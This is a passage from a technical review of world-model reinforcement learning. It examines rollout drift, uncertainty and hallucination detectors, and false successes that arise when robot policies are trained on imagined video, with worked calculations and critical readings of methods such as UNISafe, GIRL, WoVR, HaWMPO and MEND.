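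Fifty steps is also more than three times the 15 or 16 that SafeDreamer and DreamerV3 use in training, so a normal training rollout has less error than the end of these tests, which limits the damage. But some error still accumulates in the early steps, and the critic estimates long-term return from whatever state the rollout has reached. Latent safety filters can depend on longer rollouts, such as the 25 steps that Nakamura and colleagues allowed in their car experiment.

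### An early spike stays in the safety value

Berger and colleagues list UNISafe among the methods that rely on disagreement in latent space, but they did not test it. Seo and colleagues did not measure position error over long rollouts. What follows is therefore an inference from the two designs, not a reported result.

UNISafe keeps the worst score along an imagined future, so a brief spike in disagreement can be enough. Suppose that the failure classifier gives every imagined state a safe-looking 0.7, the uncertainty threshold is 0.5 and κ is 1. Disagreement is 1.2 at the first step and 0.2 at the next fourteen. The scores and their minimum are

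$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{step 1:}\quad & \min\{0.7,\ 0.5-1.2\} = -0.7 \\
\text{steps 2 to 15:}\quad & \min\{0.7,\ 0.5-0.2\} = 0.3 \\
\text{lowest score:}\quad & -0.7
\end{aligned}
$$

The filter would classify this future as unsafe even though disagreement soon returned to normal. A method that averaged disagreement over the rollout would get about 0.27 and accept it. UNISafe therefore still works despite the attractor when a rollout enters the familiar region through an unfamiliar transition, as happened in the purple rectangle.

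Suppose the rollout starts in a familiar state and disagreement is 0.2 at all fifteen steps. Each predicted step is slightly off in the same direction, so the imagined robot ends up 60 cm from the real one. The lowest score is 0.3, so the filter accepts the rollout. No threshold can separate it from an accurate rollout with the same disagreement.

Fresh images at run time help only partly, because the filter learned its safety values from imagined rollouts, without images to correct them.

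Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model's prediction can be wrong even when a transition counts as in-distribution, and that a separate ensemble may not represent the world model's own uncertainty. In their survey, Wang and colleagues likewise treat rollout error and miscalibrated uncertainty as separate failures.

### Can other signals predict the error?

Hansen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, they argue that hallucinations occur mostly where training data are sparse, and that signals from the model can show where. Their 350-million-parameter model follows the design of Dreamer 4 and learned 200 simulated tasks from video.

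Three signals estimate the model's uncertainty. The first is the distance between a predicted latent state and the state obtained by decoding it into an image and encoding that image again. The second is how much the prediction changes between successive denoising passes, and the third is how much it varies when the model starts from different random noise. Each is divided by the usual amount of movement in the scene, because fast scenes would otherwise look uncertain. On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with the loss of image accuracy.

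That strong relationship comes from a different comparison. Hansen and Wang asked which sequences, drawn from 200 very different tasks, the model predicts worst, while Berger and colleagues asked whether disagreement rises as error accumulates during rollouts of the same agent. A signal could do well on the first test just by identifying the hard tasks, yet stay flat as error grows within a single rollout. The models also differ, and none of Hansen and Wang's signals is an ensemble of separately trained networks.

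One of Hansen and Wang's examples shows the same bias towards familiar scenes before the model predicts anything. Given an image of a new maze, the model's encoder and decoder kept the agent and goal in the right places but drew the walls of a maze from the training data. They expect a large re-encoding difference in such cases. A rollout that has fully settled into familiar frames may be harder to detect this way, because the encoder and decoder reproduce those frames best.

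They also propose collecting more data where the signals are high. On ten unseen tasks, 50 such recordings per task raised the planning score from 0.276 to 0.325, compared with 0.362 for recordings of human play. More data can also reduce the errors behind an attractor, but if the signals stay low there, researchers using this method won't know where to collect it.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, tested more directly whether uncertainty rises when a rollout becomes unfamiliar. They started imagined rollouts from real states, replaced the agent's actions with random ones and divided each uncertainty score by its value under the true actions. A result of 1 means no response. These are the averages for DreamerV3 over five training runs:

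| Task | Entropy of the prediction | Latent ensemble | Wen and colleagues' "doubt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| Cheetah running | 1.14 | 1.04 | 2.33 |
| Pendulum | 1.03 | 0.91 | 1.33 |
| Crafter, an open-world game | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.49 |

The ensemble's score barely changed, which supports the doubts about disagreement in RSSMs. The ensemble did much better on a transformer world model, where the score for walking rose to 4.18 times its normal value. An ensemble's usefulness therefore seems to depend on the model it monitors.

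Unlike those of Berger and colleagues, the rollouts moved away from the recorded states over 40 steps of random actions, to about twice the distance between neighbouring recorded states. The difference may come from the actions, because a trained policy's actions usually lead back to ordinary running and random ones do not. If so, the attractor depends on both the policy and the model, and a tester who uses only random actions could miss it.

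Wen and colleagues replace the usual uncertainty estimate with a count of evidence. For each categorical variable in the latent state, the network outputs a total amount of evidence, S, and the doubt is

$$
u = \frac{2}{2+S}
$$

With S = 198 the doubt is 0.01, and with S = 2 it is 0.5. Training pulls the evidence towards zero wherever recorded transitions do not support it. Each step then has a trust, τ, that is close to 1 minus the average doubt, and the trust in a rollout of n steps is the product

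$$
C_n = \tau_1 \tau_2 \cdots \tau_n
$$

Because the trust values of the steps are multiplied, one step at 0.4 limits the whole rollout to 0.4 or below, much as UNISafe uses the value from the worst moment. Unlike a minimum, the product also falls when many steps each have slightly reduced trust. Fifteen steps at 0.95 each give 0.46.

On the cheetah task from pixels, Wen and colleagues removed 32% of the prediction error by discarding the least trusted fifth of imagined steps, compared with 19% when they ranked steps by each step's own uncertainty. Much of this gain comes from rollout length, because later steps usually have larger errors. In tests on three control tasks, discarding the deepest steps worked about as well as discarding the least trusted ones. When they compared only steps at the same depth, ranking by trust still removed up to 23% of the error, while ranking by entropy removed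 almost none on two of the tasks.

Neither Hansen and Wang's correlation nor the average curves of Berger and colleagues compare steps at equal depth. This comparison shows that a signal can carry some information about drift beyond the number of steps. But if ample evidence supports every transition in a wrong rollout, each τ is close to 1, and so is their product.

### GIRL: limiting drift with real images and a semantic check

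Hiremath (2026), in *GIRL*, tries to prevent drift during training. The paper describes drift as imagined states leaving the region that the training data cover. By that description, a rollout that ends in an attractor has not drifted, however wrong it is. The formula in the paper measures something else, the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior:

$$
\Delta_t = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t, c_t)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \le \delta_t
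$$

Here c is a short description of the image from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network that GIRL leaves unchanged, and δ is the allowed drift, or trust region. The weight of the KL term in the training loss rises when the average KL exceeds δ and falls when the average is below δ.

The allowance also changes during training. Disagreement among five predictors widens it, and a mismatch between their combined prediction and the next real image narrows it. GIRL therefore widens the allowance where the model has most to learn, while UNISafe treats the same places as failures.

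The semantic check uses a small network to recover the description c from the latent state, and the training loss penalises any mismatch. It is meant to discourage impossible scenes, such as a leg passing through the floor. An imagined rollout has no image to describe, so another network predicts the description from the recurrent memory.

Hiremath tested GIRL on 18 tasks with ten training runs each. The results below are for eight control tasks. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 1 to an expert. The last column gives the average KL over 1,000-step predictions.

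| Agent | Score | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.67 | 4.81 |
| GIRL without the image description | 0.72 | 3.12 |
| GIRL with a fixed KL weight | 0.70 | 2.89 |
| GIRL | 0.81 | 2.14 |

The drift comparison is tilted toward GIRL, because Hiremath gives GIRL's prior descriptions of the real future images and gives DreamerV3 no such help. The version of GIRL without image descriptions is a fairer comparison. Its drift is 35% lower than DreamerV3's, compared with 56% lower when the descriptions are included. Even the 35% figure is uncertain, because each agent's KL depends on its own latent space. An encoder that ignored the image could bring the KL to zero without predicting anything.

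Other parts of the paper need checking. In the introduction, Hiremath claims an error bound without the factor 1/(1−γ)², but the theorem contains that factor, which is 40,000 at GIRL's discount of 0.995. Hiremath also predicts that an agent will fail a difficult swing-up task if its drift at step 250 exceeds 0.000025, and estimates GIRL's drift at that step to be about 0.5, yet all ten GIRL agents solved the task. The text on robot-hand tasks has zeros where the drift reductions should be, and the code is not yet public. The higher scores may be real, but they need independent confirmation.

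Hiremath did not test rollouts that look familiar but are wrong, so we have to work out from the equations whether they would pass. One advantage of the KL measure over disagreement is that it uses a real image. If the model predicts a running robot and the image shows a fallen one, the posterior and prior should differ, however familiar running is. But like DreamerV3's KL terms, the limit covers only one-step predictions on recorded experience, so a small error at each step can stay within it. The model has no posterior during imagination, so the limit cannot stop a rollout that is already heading for an attractor. The 1,000-step measurement could expose an attractor, but only for actions that somebody has carried out.

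The semantic check would probably accept the rollout as well. If the memory has drifted to representing a running robot, the network will predict a description of a running robot, and the latent state will match it because both come from the same wrong memory. The check can discourage scenes that make no sense, but this scene is an ordinary one that appears at the wrong moment.

### KL collapse as a warning

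In the preprint *When the World Model Lies*, Khassanov (2026) proposes using the KL divergence as an early warning sign. The preprint studies DreamerV3 on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and almost never receives a reward. After 500,000 steps, imagined reward was about 50 times the recorded reward. Khassanov reports that the KL collapsed about 50,000 steps before this gap appeared, with a correlation of −0.91.

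The project page does not state whether the agent learned from images. AntMaze normally supplies position and joint readings, so the result may not apply to agents trained from pixels. The averages over five training runs follow, with the ratio calculated from the two rewards.

| Steps | Imagined reward | Recorded reward | Ratio | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 | 0.65 |
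| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 50 | 0.35 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 67 | 0.22 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 67 | 0.18 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 50 | 0.15 |

The overestimate is large and consistent with what Berger and colleagues found, although Khassanov compared averages and did not replay the imagined actions. The evidence that KL gives an early warning is much weaker. The ratio was already 50 at 100,000 steps, when the KL was still 0.65. Khassanov suggests acting when the KL falls below 0.5 or when the difference between imagined and recorded reward exceeds 0.1. On these averages, the difference reaches 0.1 at about 100,000 steps, but the KL, by interpolation, does not fall to 0.5 until about 150,000, so it gives the later warning.

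The correlation is not persuasive either, because the KL falls and the gap grows throughout training. The number of training steps predicts the gap at least as well as the KL does, with a correlation of 0.99 across the published averages, including the one at step 0. The KL also normally falls as a model learns, because its predictions get closer to what the images show. When Khassanov switched to a version of AntMaze with frequent reward, the gap stayed below 0.05, which points to scarce reward data as a cause.

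Wen and colleagues trained DreamerV3 in a maze with a sealed room, then opened the room and tested whether the KL could be used to distinguish images of it from images of familiar rooms. The KL scored 0.24, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it was usually lower in the unfamiliar room. An alarm triggered by high KL would have given no warning, and an alarm triggered by low KL would also go off when the model predicts well.

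Khassanov's first remedy is to increase the weight of the KL term when the KL drops below 0.5. In standard DreamerV3 this would do nothing, because the loss ignores the KL below 1 nat. The second remedy penalises rewards on which several reward models disagree, and the third replays rare successes more often. Based on a calculation rather than on trained agents, Khassanov estimates that all three together would shrink the gap about fourteenfold.

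## False successes in robot policies trained on imagined video, and detectors for them

Dreamer's reward network predicts reward from the latent state. Some robotics groups now train policies inside world models that generate video, and a separate network classifies whether the generated frames show the robot completing its task. If the model generates a banana on a plate when the real robot would have dropped it, the policy receives full reward for actions that would fail in reality.

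### Practice on generated frames

These policies are usually vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output a short series of movements. They first learn by imitating human demonstrations, so they perform poorly in situations the demonstrations do not cover. Reinforcement learning can improve them further, but it needs many attempts, which are slow and expensive on a real robot but can be simulated in a world model.

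Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, adapted a 5-billion-parameter video generator for this purpose. It receives the first frame of the episode, the four latest frames and the robot's next actions, and generates the next few frames by removing noise. The policy then chooses more actions from the result. A small classifier, R, reads the generated frame, õ, and the reward is 1 if R gives at least a 50% probability that the frame shows success:

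$$
r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R(\tilde o) \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

The policy and the classifier therefore both depend on the video the world model generates. The rollouts can also be far longer than Dreamer's 15 or 16 steps. In WoVR's robot experiments, an episode could last 160 steps on one arm and 224 on another. After training, the robot runs the policy without the world model.

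When researchers use a video model only to produce extra training data, the policy does not decide which situations the model has to predict. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that in imagined training the generated data follow the current policy, and errors compound along the trajectories that policy chooses. One system it describes, World-VLA-Loop, feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the world model because a fixed model fails most often in states that a changed policy visits.

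*WorldGuide* (2026) describes models trained only on expert demonstrations as biased towards predicting success, the same bias that Dreamer 4's designers tried to avoid. Jiang and colleagues instead record the robot policies' own attempts, many of which fail.

### How an impossible transition becomes a reward

Suppose a gripper closes just beside a banana. In reality the fingers would come up empty, but in the generated video the banana rises with them. Every frame after that can look normal, as the gripper carries the banana across the table and releases it above a plate. The classifier correctly labels the final frame, which shows a banana on a plate, as a success. The only error was one transition, perhaps a hundred steps earlier, and the classifier misses it because it only judges whether a frame shows success.

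The policy learns through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs a group of rollouts and rewards each one for doing better than the group's average. The advantage of rollout i is

$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}
$$

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. If seven of eight rollouts fail and the eighth ends in a false success, the false success has an advantage of 2.47 and each failure has −0.35. The missed grasp therefore becomes the behaviour that training encourages most. The Doom agent exploited its model in a similar way, but it was rewarded for surviving and this policy is rewarded for a picture.

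Jiang and colleagues show an example in which the model imagines a successful grasp but the real execution fails. They also plot imagined and real success during training in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks whose simulator serves as the real environment. Imagined success can keep rising while real success lags. They compare success rates directly but do not replay the same actions in the model and the simulator, so the comparison cannot show which transitions went wrong.

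Replacing the small classifier with a large vision-language model made the policy improve faster at first, but the final success rate was similar and rollouts took about three times as long. The larger model looks at four consecutive frames and rates progress from 0 to 10. Four frames could in principle reveal a banana that jumps into the gripper, but its training labels covered only progress.

### Rollouts that begin near the critical moment

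WoVR's main way of avoiding false successes is to reduce how much the model has to imagine. Some of its rollouts, which Jiang and colleagues call keyframe-initialized rollouts, begin shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail, such as just before a grasp. The model receives four real frames from just before that point, and the first frame of the episode as a reference for the overall scene.

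To see why this could help, suppose the grasp comes at step 80, the model generates eight frames at a time, and each group of frames has a 3% chance of a serious error. A rollout from the start of the episode needs ten groups to get past the grasp, so it has a 26% chance of at least one serious error. A rollout that begins just before the grasp needs only one group, so its chance is 3%. In the paper's illustrated example, the real attempt failed. The rollout from the start ends in success, while the rollout from the keyframe correctly predicts the failure.

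WoVR also retrains the world model partway through, on recordings of the improved policy. The table shows how much each part contributed in simulation, measured by average success rate over two groups of LIBERO tasks. The policy began with one demonstration per task.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% |
| World model trained on 1,500 recordings of the original policy | 75.8% |
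| World model trained on 2,500 recordings of the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 original and 1,000 new recordings, no keyframe starts | 79.7% |
| Full WoVR | 82.5% |

Keyframe starts added 2.8 percentage points. Taking the last 1,000 recordings from the improved policy instead of the original one added 5.0 points, with the same amount of data. These are single averages reported without the spread between training runs, so the 2.8-point gain in particular could partly be chance. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes a related remedy for planners. A search over actions drives the model into states it never saw in training, so the method keeps adding new trajectories and retraining on them.

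On real robots, Jiang and colleagues compared their full method minus the retraining step with the original policy and with WMPO, an earlier method that also trains in a video model. They did not test a version without keyframe starts. Each result below covers 90 attempts, 30 on each of three tasks.

| Robot arm | Original policy | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Panda | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
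| AgileX Piper | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

The improvement on the Franka arm is too large to be chance. On the Piper, whose position readings are noisy, WoVR's lead over WMPO is nine attempts in 90 and could be chance. Since WoVR and WMPO differ in several ways, neither row isolates the effect of keyframe starts. To avoid retraining on real robots, the group recorded policies saved at several stages of the original training, which gave the world model a wider range of behaviour to learn from.

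Keyframe starts are limited because the starting moment is fixed for each task, based on where the original policy usually approaches failure. If the improved policy grasps reliably but fails when it lets go, the world model still has to generate all the video between the grasp and the release.

### Smaller rewards for suspicious successes

WoVR treats every imagined success as equally good. *HaWMPO*, a method from September 2026 that builds on WoVR's world model, estimates how reliable each group of eight frames is and reduces the reward for doubtful ones.

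The estimate comes from a separate network, the hallucination scorer. To train it, the researchers took recordings of successful and failed attempts, had the world model predict the frames that should follow from the recorded actions, and compared the predictions with the real frames. They measured how well the two matched in content, in depth and in motion, and added a general rating of image quality. With each of the four measures, q, on a scale from 0 to 1, the target score is

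$$
h = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(q_{\text{content}} + q_{\text{depth}} + q_{\text{motion}} + q_{\text{quality}})
$$

The scorer learns to predict h from the generated frames, the actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout. It needs real future frames only during its own training, so it can score imagined rollouts, which have none.

People marked 18 of 50 groups of LIBERO frames as hallucinated, and the scorer detected these with an AUROC of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.99). AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using poor image quality alone as the detector gave an AUROC of 0.31, which is below chance, so the hallucinated frames tended to look better than the accurate ones. Image quality still makes up a quarter of the training target, so a prediction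 with perfectly sharp frames that was wrong in every other respect would have a target score of only 0.75 out of 1.

#### What the weighting does to a false success

During policy training, the original reward R becomes

$$
\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R
$$

where H is the scorer's average for that group of frames and α sets the strength of the penalty. Take eight rollouts with six failures, one genuine success with H = 0.1 and one false success with H = 0.7. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are as follows.

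| α | Genuine success | False success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 1.62 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 0.3 | 1.83 | 1.39 | −0.54 |
| 1 | 2.34 | 0.47 | −0.47 |

With the penalty, training encourages the false success less than the genuine one, but it still encourages both. If the false success is the only success in the group, the penalty has no effect. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks in proportion to the single nonzero reward, so the advantage is again 2.47 for any α in the table. This matters most early in training and on hard tasks, when genuine successes are rare.

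The formula can also miss errors that occur before the task is complete, because R is zero until then and scaling it has no effect. If the banana rises impossibly at step 40 and reaches the plate at step 120, only the score at step 120 affects the reward, and by then the video shows an ordinary banana on a plate. A score for the whole rollout, such as the product that Wen and colleagues use, would still reflect the error at step 40. This follows from the published equations, but *HaWMPO* does not test it.

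#### How much the scorer added

After 200 training steps, the policy performs clearly better on LIBERO than the original, but most of the gain does not come from the scorer. The middle column shows HaWMPO without the scorer, which amounts to WoVR without retraining.

| Task group | Original policy | Without the scorer | With the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
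| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

The scorer accounts for 2.8 of the 15 points. It helped most on Spatial, where the version with it was ahead at every measured stage of training. On Object, the version without the scorer reached 54.2% after 120 steps, higher than either version at the end of training. On Goal, the scorer slightly reduced success at the usual α of 0.3, but increasing α to 1 raised success to 66.2%. The best penalty therefore depends on the task, and finding it required tests outside the world model.

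The researchers also trained policies for a real G1 robot on two tasks, putting a tissue in a box and hanging headphones on a stand. The original policy succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, WoVR in 29 and HaWMPO in 32. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance in 40 attempts, and *HaWMPO* calls the evidence preliminary.

HaWMPO trains a policy against its detector, since a rollout that the detector wrongly rates as reliable gets more reward than one it rates as unreliable. The policy could therefore drift towards false successes that the detector misses. The higher success rates suggest that this did not ruin training within 200 steps. But the check against human labels used 50 separate groups of frames, so it does not show whether the detector stayed accurate over a whole rollout or on the behaviour the policy had learned by the end of training.

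### Signals for different stages of the model

HaWMPO's scorer outputs a single number, which does not show which part of the world model failed. Hansen and Wang distinguish three failures. First, the encoder and decoder may reconstruct the current scene incorrectly, as with the maze whose walls came from the training data. Second, the dynamics may predict the most common continuation of the video regardless of the action. Third, errors may build up over a rollout until something impossible happens, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

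Each of the three signals from the previous section targets one of these failures. The re-encoding difference for a predicted state, ẑ, is

$$
u_r = \lVert \hat z - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z)) \rVert
$$

The change in ẑ after decoding and re-encoding rises when ẑ decodes into an unfamiliar picture. Instability, the change between denoising passes, rises when the model's inputs, including the action, constrain its prediction too little. Variation, the spread of predictions across different random noise, rises when the same past and action lead to different futures. None of these measures needs labels or extra training.

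Hansen and Wang found a correlation of about 0.80 between the signals and lost accuracy, and also tested whether the signals could identify two kinds of failure. They counted a rollout as diverged if its frames were no more accurate than repeating the last real frame. They counted actions as ignored if swapping them between recordings raised prediction error by no more than 10%. The figures are AUROCs.

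| Detector | Actions ignored | Rollout diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variation | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of movement in the scene | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance from the training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |

The signals do not distinguish the stages well. Re-encoding, designed to detect faults in the encoder and decoder, was the best detector of ignored actions. Instability was the best detector of divergence, which variation was designed to detect. Hansen and Wang take the agreement between these different signals as evidence that they all track a real underlying error, but an engineer would still need another test to find out which part to repair.

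The divergence figures in the table are also somewhat doubtful, because the amount of movement in the scene did almost as well as the signals. In a nearly still scene, repeating the last frame is hard to beat, so even a decent prediction can count as diverged. The signals are also large in those scenes, because they are divided by the amount of movement. Some of their success, including part of the correlation of 0.80, may therefore reflect how little moves rather than how wrong the model is. This problem affects the scores for ignored actions less, since all three signals beat movement there by at least 0.065.

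#### Resampling the recordings

Hansen and Wang attribute all three failures to gaps in the training data, which they tried to close in two ways. The simpler one was to train the model further on the existing recordings, sampling every task equally often instead of every frame. The amount of video varied widely across the 200 training tasks. The 20 with the most video supplied 26% of all frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%.

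After this extra training, rollout accuracy was 0.88 decibels higher, which corresponds to about 18% less squared pixel error. All three signals fell, and the model became more responsive to actions. Some of the improvement could come from the additional training. A fairer comparison keeps the encoder, decoder and amount of training the same and changes only how the dynamics model draws its data. In that comparison, drawing data equally accounts for 0.46 decibels, or about 10% less error, and for nearly all of the greater response to actions.

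#### Collecting the recordings that the model needs

Changing how the recordings are used cannot help with situations they don't contain, so the second method uses the re-encoding signal to choose new experience to collect. The world model imagines the results of several candidate sequences of 32 actions. The agent carries out the first 16 actions of the sequence with the highest signal, then plans again. This steers the agent towards the situations the model currently predicts worst.

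The test used ten tasks that were new to the model and 50 recordings per task from each source. Accuracy is relative to repeating the last frame, so a negative number means the model did worse than a still picture. The planning score runs from 0 to 1.

| Recordings added | Rollout accuracy | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 dB | 0.276 |
| The agent does nothing | +0.66 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 dB | 0.228 |
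| Actions with the highest signal | +3.00 dB | 0.325 |
| Trained expert | +2.84 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 dB | 0.362 |
| All of them together | +4.02 dB | 0.390 |

Targeted collection scored about 90% as high as expert or human recordings, without needing anyone who could already do the task. It was clearly better than random actions for planning, but only slightly better for picture accuracy. Each score comes from three episodes per task, so small differences mean little.

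In the rows for random actions and no actions, the new recordings made the generated frames far more accurate, yet the agent planned worse than with no new recordings. A world model therefore shouldn't be judged by its video alone. One possible reason for the worse planning, separate from the world model, is that the planner begins its search from the actions of a policy that imitates recordings. A policy that has imitated random movement would give it a poor start.

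Hansen and Wang collected this experience in simulators. On a real robot, the actions with the highest signal may be ones that nobody recorded because they were dangerous. The accuracy tests used sequences of only 24 frames. Hansen and Wang also did not train a policy to keep the signals low. Such training would reward the policy for finding errors that the signals miss, whereas their collection method looks for actions that produce high signals.

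### MEND: finding the part of the prediction that is wrong

Video models with billions of parameters are costly to retrain. *MEND*, from September 2026, tries to find and repair errors without changing the world model. It works on a model that represents each image as a grid of 196 latent vectors, or tokens, each describing one patch of the scene.

Its definition of hallucination does not depend on the size of the error. Let R(z) be the set of states that the real environment could reach from z in one step under any action, and R(z, a) the smaller set that it could reach under the action a. A predicted next state, ẑ, can be wrong in two ways:

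$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{unreachable state:}\quad & \hat z \notin R(z) \\
\text{wrong outcome of the action:}\quad & \hat z \in R(z) \text{ but } \hat z \notin R(z,a)
\end{aligned}
$$

An agent that passes through a wall is in an unreachable state. A robot may instead close its fingers one centimetre too far to the left and still appear to grip the banana firmly. A slightly different action could have produced that grip, so the state is reachable, but it is the wrong outcome for the action taken.

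MEND trains a small network on about 500 recorded trajectories. Training adds random noise to the real next state and teaches the network to predict the direction back. At run time, the network examines the world model's prediction and outputs an arrow, s, for each token. Long arrows mean that the prediction is far from anything the network considers reachable. The total length of the arrows detects a hallucination, the longest ones show which patches are suspect, and moving the prediction along them corrects it:

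$$
\text{score} = \lVert s \rVert^2, \qquad \hat z_{\text{corrected}} = \hat z + \sigma^2 s
$$

where σ is the amount of noise that the network assumes. The correction repeats this step up to ten times, takes only part of each step and pulls the result back towards the original prediction.

The researchers tested MEND in two simulated navigation tasks. For localisation, a random guess would score 0.50.

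| Task | Detection (AUROC) | Simple statistical detector | Localisation | Error removed from one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 6.4% |
| PointMaze | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 3.0% |

The correction slightly reduced the error of at least 98% of single predictions. In longer rollouts on Wall, correcting every step reduced the error by 8.2% at step 1, 5.6% at step 5 and 3.5% at step 9. The corrected prediction at step 9 was about 54% less accurate than an uncorrected one at step 1.

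*MEND* explains why a bigger improvement is unlikely. Suppose an imagined agent is 3 cm inside a wall and also 4 cm too far along the corridor, for a total error of 5 cm. The network can detect that the agent is inside the wall and move it out, but it leaves the 4 cm error along the corridor because both positions are reachable. Rollouts that have settled into familiar but wrong states, as in the experiments by Berger and colleagues, may have mostly this second kind of error.

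The detection scores do not quite measure detection of hallucinations as defined, because the researchers could not observe the set of reachable states. Instead, they ranked the predictions by error and labelled the worse half as hallucinated. This is reasonable in their tasks, where each action has only one possible result. But it labels half of all predictions as hallucinations however good the model is, and it can give a small error in a wall's position the same label as an agent walking through the wall.

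MEND also uses only the current and predicted states, not the action. The researchers tried a separate detector for wrong outcomes of an action, but its AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. Giving the action to the main network did not help either. MEND could therefore fail to detect a prediction that shows a firm grip after a near miss.

Localisation held up better than correction in long rollouts. At step 17 in PointMaze, the imagined agent was in a part of the maze the real one never visited, but the longest arrows still marked the incorrectly predicted patches. The most suspect fifth of the tokens contained over 80% of the error, compared with about a third after a single step. No policy or planner used the corrected predictions, so nobody knows whether the corrections lead to better actions. A policy trained to avoid high scores could also learn to make plausible errors, such as misplacing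 the agent along a corridor, instead of impossible ones, such as moving it through a wall.

### Collisions on the way to a success

None of the four studies includes a safety cost. WoVR and HaWMPO base the reward only on whether the task succeeded, so a robot that knocks over a glass and then puts the banana on the plate still earns a reward of 1. MEND's example of an agent passing through a wall comes closer to a safety test, but its results do not separate such errors from harmless ones.

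HaWMPO's weighting is cautious for rewards because it reduces doubtful ones, but applying it unchanged to costs would be unsafe because it would understate danger. With α = 1 and H = 0.7, an imagined collision with a cost of 1 would count as 0.3. If the model missed the collision, the cost would be 0 with or without the weighting. UNISafe avoids both problems by treating the uncertain transition itself as a failure.

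A detector can also find most errors in the picture and still miss the loss of an obstacle. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* tests for that loss in a driving agent. A probe could tell from posterior latent states whether an obstacle was present, with an AUROC of 0.85. On imagined states, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.71 over 15 steps. Ensemble disagreement detected obstacles barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. Part of the probe's decline could come from imagined states representing the obstacle in a form that a probe suited to posterior states reads less well. But the agent's behaviour also suggests that the obstacle was lost, because the agent avoided no obstacles unless it received extra coordinates while driving.
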